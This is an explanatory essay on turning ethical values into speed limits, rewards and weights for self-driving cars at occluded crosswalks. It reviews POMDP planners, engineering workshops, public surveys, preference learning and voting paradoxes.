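A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van at a crosswalk might become visible only when the car is 8 metres away. If the norm is that the car must always be able to stop in time, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² may approach at up to 28 km/h. A stricter norm might add that stopping must not throw the passengers forward, which limits braking to about 2 m/s² and the approach speed to 17 km/h. The permitted speed therefore depends on which norm somebody chooses, and is easy to calculate after that.

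Designers can turn a norm into either a threshold or a weight. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) connects this choice to moral philosophy. Rule-based mathematics, such as a constraint, parallels deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties, while cost-based mathematics parallels consequentialism, which judges actions by results. Thornton uses a third theory, virtue ethics, to help motivate the relative weights of following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law.

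### Planning for a pedestrian nobody can see

Thornton applied VSD to the hidden crosswalk using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is unknown. A POMDP specifies the possible states, the probable effects of each action, a reward for each state and action, and the sensor readings expected in each state. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and updates it after each observation.

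Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of someone being in the crosswalk is 20%. On an open road the sensors miss 5% of pedestrians, so if they detect no one, the probability falls to about 1%. Behind the van they miss 90%, so detecting no one lowers the probability only to 18%.

Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, describes a preliminary version. The state consists of the car's speed, its position along a 60-metre path, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. The planner chooses among 11 settings, from 0% to 100% of the desired speed. Thornton set the rewards by hand:

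- +100 for reaching the end of the path
- −50 for not yielding while a pedestrian is crossing
- −5 for driving faster than 6 metres per second when the car cannot see a pedestrian crossing.

Thornton describes the last penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the penalty for a collision. But the list has no separate penalty for a collision, and the penalty for failing to yield is only ten times the penalty for driving too fast.

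In the main simulation, a pedestrian stood in the crosswalk behind the parked vehicle. A simple controller that slowed the car in proportion to the hidden area sped up again too early and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP planner slowed the car to about 2 metres per second. At that speed, the steering software planned less far ahead and could no longer find a way round the parked vehicle, so the car crept up behind it and got stuck.

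The rewards help to explain the crawl. The belief began at 50%, so each step of movement carried an average penalty of 25 points, and four steps would cancel the whole reward for finishing. The sensor model was also crude. When nobody was crossing, it treated every observation as equally likely, including the detection of a pedestrian, so a clear view did little to lower the belief that someone was crossing. Thornton named this as the main thing to improve.

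The planner also used an approximation called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. It therefore ignores the benefit of moving to a place with a better view. Thornton considered this suitable because the actions did not gather information, but a car that edges past a parked van sees more of the crosswalk.

### Two design rounds and a road test

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, present the first full round of the method. Thornton also summarises it in a book edited by Meyer and Beiker, *Road Vehicle Automation 6* (2019). The stakeholders were the car, its occupants, the pedestrian, the authority behind the traffic laws, and the parked vehicle. Cyclists and bystanders had to wait for later rounds. The designers then turned the values into three terms of a reward function:

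| Values | What the planner measures | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, legality, care and respect for others, fairness, respect for authority | Speed v and distance d to the crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing | −w₁v²/d, and a further penalty for being at the crosswalk |
| Mobility, individual autonomy | Speed while nobody is crossing | +w₂v |
| Trust and transparency, comfort | Change in speed from one step to the next | −w₃(change in speed)² |

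(The published formula adds a small constant to d, so that the penalty stays finite at the crosswalk.)

The safety term penalises the car according to the braking rate it would need to stop within distance d, which is v²/2d at speed v. At 25 metres from the crosswalk, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would have to brake at 2 m/s², and one travelling at 5 metres per second at only 0.5 m/s². This improves on the preliminary version, which penalised creeping past a pedestrian as much as driving past at full speed.

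A simplified calculation shows what the weights do. Suppose the planner looks only one step ahead, ignores smoothness, and believes with probability p that someone is crossing. The expected reward is

$$(1-p)\,w_2 v - p\,w_1\frac{v^2}{d}$$

which is highest at

$$v = \frac{(1-p)\,w_2}{2p\,w_1}\,d$$

With equal weights and 20 metres to go, the best speed is 10 metres per second if p is 50%, and 2.5 if p is 80%. Doubling the safety weight halves the speed. If p stayed constant, the car's speed would fall in proportion to the remaining distance and it would never arrive, so it depends on its sensors to lower p as it approaches.

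The team tested the planner in an automated Ford Fusion on a closed course and compared it with a deliberately simple controller that braked only after detecting the pedestrian. The POMDP planner slowed the car before anyone was visible, as intended, but its acceleration was jerky. Smoothness was one of the aims, so Thornton listed this as something to improve, and a design round is supposed to end by identifying such shortcomings.

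The test supports planning for unseen pedestrians, but it is much weaker evidence for VSD. An engineer who had never heard of the method could have built the same planner, and it would have outperformed the simple controller just as clearly. As Thornton summarises it, the empirical part of the round consisted of test drives and did not include asking pedestrians or passengers what they thought of the car's behaviour.

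The thesis reports a second round, also tested on a closed course. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a version from the thesis that rewards safety and legality separately, whereas the first round merged the two rewards. This version also records whether the pedestrian is walking, stopped or distracted.

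The designers appear to have chosen the rewards themselves, without using records of human driving. Thornton set them by hand in the preliminary version, and the 2019 summary gives the weights only as symbols and does not derive them from recordings. According to Kapania and colleagues, Thornton did use empirical data for the probability that a pedestrian starts or stops crossing.

### The same values, a different car

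Kapania and colleagues used Thornton's specifications of safety and legality, efficiency, and smoothness to build a different controller. It has four modes: normal driving, yielding, hard braking, and speeding up to clear the crosswalk when it is too late to stop. They made efficiency more specific by requiring the car to yield only once a pedestrian starts to cross.

Kapania and colleagues compared the two designs in 1,500 simulated crossings, 750 for each. Both kept a safe distance from the pedestrian. When the pedestrian was waiting for the car to pass, Thornton's planner slowed down anyway, in case the person stepped out, while the new controller drove on. They count this as a gain in efficiency. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Thornton's planner, because they fixed the pedestrian's posture at "stopped", which removed one of the clues the planner uses.

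A passenger may find the slowing unnecessary, while a parent holding a child's hand at the kerb may find it considerate. Both controllers serve all three values on the list, so the list gives no basis for choosing between them. The new controller also assumes that the car can see the pedestrian start to move. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, a car that waits to see movement before slowing could have too little room to stop.

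### Asking engineers

In 2016 NHTSA asked manufacturers to explain how they had dealt with conflicts among values. Some replied that no engineering method existed for this, and NHTSA dropped the request a year later. Millar, Paz and colleagues tried to supply one in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (2020) by turning value-sensitive design into a four-hour workshop. They considered the original method too open-ended for engineers, who want a process they can repeat.

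Sixteen people from companies linked to the car industry worked on a crosswalk case. A car is 100 feet away at 25 mph, and a pedestrian at the kerb has a 20% probability of stepping out. The participants received the relevant Californian law and curves for stopping distance and injury. In small groups, they:

1. listed at least 20 stakeholders
2. chose three to five of them and wrote down their goals and values
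3. completed the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …" for up to four conflicts
4. tried to resolve one conflict
5. sketched a solution and presented it.

The workbook offered three ways to resolve a conflict between values. Designers can dissolve it, for example with a footbridge that lets both the car and the pedestrian keep moving. They can compromise by partly satisfying each value. Or they can make a trade-off, which here means satisfying one value at the expense of the other.

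The car could stop by braking at 2 m/s² if it started at once. After one second of waiting it would need 3.2 m/s², and after two seconds 7.7 m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. The participants still had to decide how much braking room to give up for the sake of the 80% of cases in which the pedestrian stays put, and the workbook gives no method for turning a 20% probability into an answer. Millar and colleagues acknowledge that the framework contains no formulas for ethical questions. The stakeholder list may have included children and wheelchair users, but people from industry spoke for them.

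### Asking the public

Surveys can reach more people and produce actual weights. Geisslinger used a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment to weight the principles that the planner from Munich uses to distribute risk. One minimises the total risk to everybody, another reduces differences in risk between people, a third limits the greatest possible harm, and a fourth considers who is responsible for the danger.

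The 247 participants answered without knowing which road user they would be. This is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a device for making people judge fairly. It is useful here because people tend to agree that a car should minimise total risk, but prefer one that protects them when they are inside it.

Geisslinger treats each question as an inequality. The trajectory a participant prefers must have a lower weighted cost than the alternative, which rules out some combinations of weights. In an invented example, the cost is w_T times the total risk plus w_E times the difference between two people's risks.

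| Question | First option | Second option | Preferred | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risks of 2 and 2 | Risks of 3 and 0 | First | w_T is less than 3w_E |
| 2 | Risks of 4 and 4 | Risks of 5 and 1 | Second | w_T is more than 2w_E |

This participant accepts some inequality to lower the total, but only at a rate between 2 and 3. More questions would narrow the range. But if another participant answers the first question the opposite way, no pair of weights fits both people's answers, and the analyst needs a rule for combining those answers.

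The sample was biased, so its weights cannot be taken as the public's view. A representative sample would fix that. But even with perfect weights, a planner would still need a figure for how much risk a saved minute is worth, because these principles govern only who bears the risk.

Researchers can study that trade-off by showing people pairs of driving clips and asking which they prefer. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues described a method that fits a reward function to such choices and picks each new pair to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. The mathematics resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but the data are people's judgments of driving instead of their own driving. People can therefore approve of a style they don't practise themselves, and can judge as pedestrians as well as drivers. However, watching clips doesn't expose anyone to the danger or delay being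 judged.

Disagreement is hard to see in the fitted weights. If 80% of answers favour the slower clip, the model gives it a reward 1.39 higher than the faster clip's, whether everyone usually chooses the slower clip or four people in five always choose it and the fifth never does. A single setting suits everyone fairly well in the first case, but in the second it overrules a consistent minority, who may be pedestrians.

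### Designing around conflicts

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, argue that value-sensitive design recognises conflicts between values but has no formal way to handle those that change with the situation or involve opponents. They build the design process around these conflicts. In the model they use, an agent faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, no available strategy clearly serves its goals better than the others. Beliefs matter because two cars meeting where the road narrows may each wrongly expect the other not to give way.

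They propose to find conflicts before the car reaches the road:

1. Make cautious first assumptions about what stakeholders value.
2. Build a simple model of how the car and other road users interact, including their goals, beliefs and possible actions.
3. Search the model by computer for situations in which the goals clash.
4. Show these situations to stakeholders, for example as animations.
5. Correct the assumptions and the model, and repeat the search.

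Cyclists, for instance, may feel intimidated by a car passing at a legal distance. If the model gives little weight to their comfort, the search will find many such passes. Designers can then vary the lighting or the road surface in the animation and ask what makes a pass unpleasant. They might learn that spray and noise matter as well as distance, which measurements of distance alone would not have shown.

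The results go into what Rakow and colleagues call a value-aligned operational design domain. An ordinary operational design domain lists the roads, weather and speeds a car is built for. The value-aligned version also states which values take priority in which conditions, and when the car must hand the decision to somebody else. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a car that puts punctuality before saving energy on the way to an important meeting, and may do the reverse on a leisure trip. If neither value has priority, the car can ask the passenger or the fleet's control centre.

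Asking the passenger works for choosing a route, but there is no time to ask at a crosswalk. The passenger also has a stake in the outcome, and the pedestrian gets no say. Rakow and colleagues' method is better at finding conflicts than at settling them. They present a design concept rather than a tested car, and they do not specify how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned.

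### Who settles a conflict?

VSD also has no agreed rule for what designers should do when the people they consult want different things, although it offers guidance on whom to consult and when to revise. A survey by Friedman (2017) covers 14 VSD methods and lists how to resolve value tensions among the questions that designers face.

Gerdes, Thornton and Millar, in the volume edited by Meyer and Beiker, suggest three strategies much like those in the workshop: prioritise one value, compromise, or reframe the problem. Prioritising safety means fixing an appropriate level of it and then pursuing the other values as far as possible, which again requires a threshold such as R_max. A compromise in a cost function again requires weights. Reframing the problem, for example by building a footbridge, avoids the number, but few engineers have the authority to make such changes.

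Voting may not help either. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely, wait behind, or cross the centre line to pass with plenty of room. Three stakeholders rank the options:

| Stakeholder | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming driver | Pass closely | Wait | Cross the line |
| Cyclist | Wait | Cross the line | Pass closely |
| Passenger | Cross the line | Pass closely | Wait |

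Passing closely beats waiting by two votes to one, waiting beats crossing the line, and crossing the line beats passing closely. Whichever option the designers choose, a majority prefers another one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century. Another round of consultation removes it only if somebody changes their mind.

The company running the process can also influence the outcome by choosing whom to invite, which cases to discuss and when to stop. In Thornton's first round, adding the drivers behind the car as stakeholders would have strengthened the case for a higher speed, and adding local parents the case for a lower one.

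Defenders of VSD can reply that it was never presented as a formula. *About VSD* commits the method to "progress (not perfection)". The alternatives have no neutral rule either. An analyst who estimates weights from driving data must decide which behaviour counts as a mistake, and whoever sets a risk threshold must decide what to compare it with. VSD at least records those decisions. If a planner's safety weight comes with a list of the values behind it, a cyclists' group can point out what is missing, which it could not do if it saw only the number.

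The comparison in the reply is sound, but it supports the process more than the numbers. A documented weight can still be a bad one, and a car needs its first setting before any complaints come in. The procedure would be more convincing if the company named in advance someone outside the company to make the final decision.

### What driving data can contribute

In the empirical investigation, stakeholders can use recordings of human driving to see what happens now. Suppose that drivers typically pass a hidden crosswalk at 20 mph, and that parents at a consultation want self-driving cars to pass it at 12. Over the last 30 metres, the lower speed adds about 2.2 seconds to each car's trip. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², it also cuts the stopping distance from 10.2 metres to 4.7. The parents and the passengers can then debate whether the shorter stopping distance is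 worth the delay, and they can still decide that 20 mph was always too fast.

Stakeholders can also use data to correct a choice they have already made. Gerdes, Thornton and Millar warn that some drivers may overtake a self-driving car that is too cautious at crosswalks, which would put pedestrians in a different kind of danger. If recordings from the first months showed many drivers overtaking the car when it was going 12 mph, the parents would have reason to reconsider the speed, or to ask the city to ban parking beside the crosswalk.
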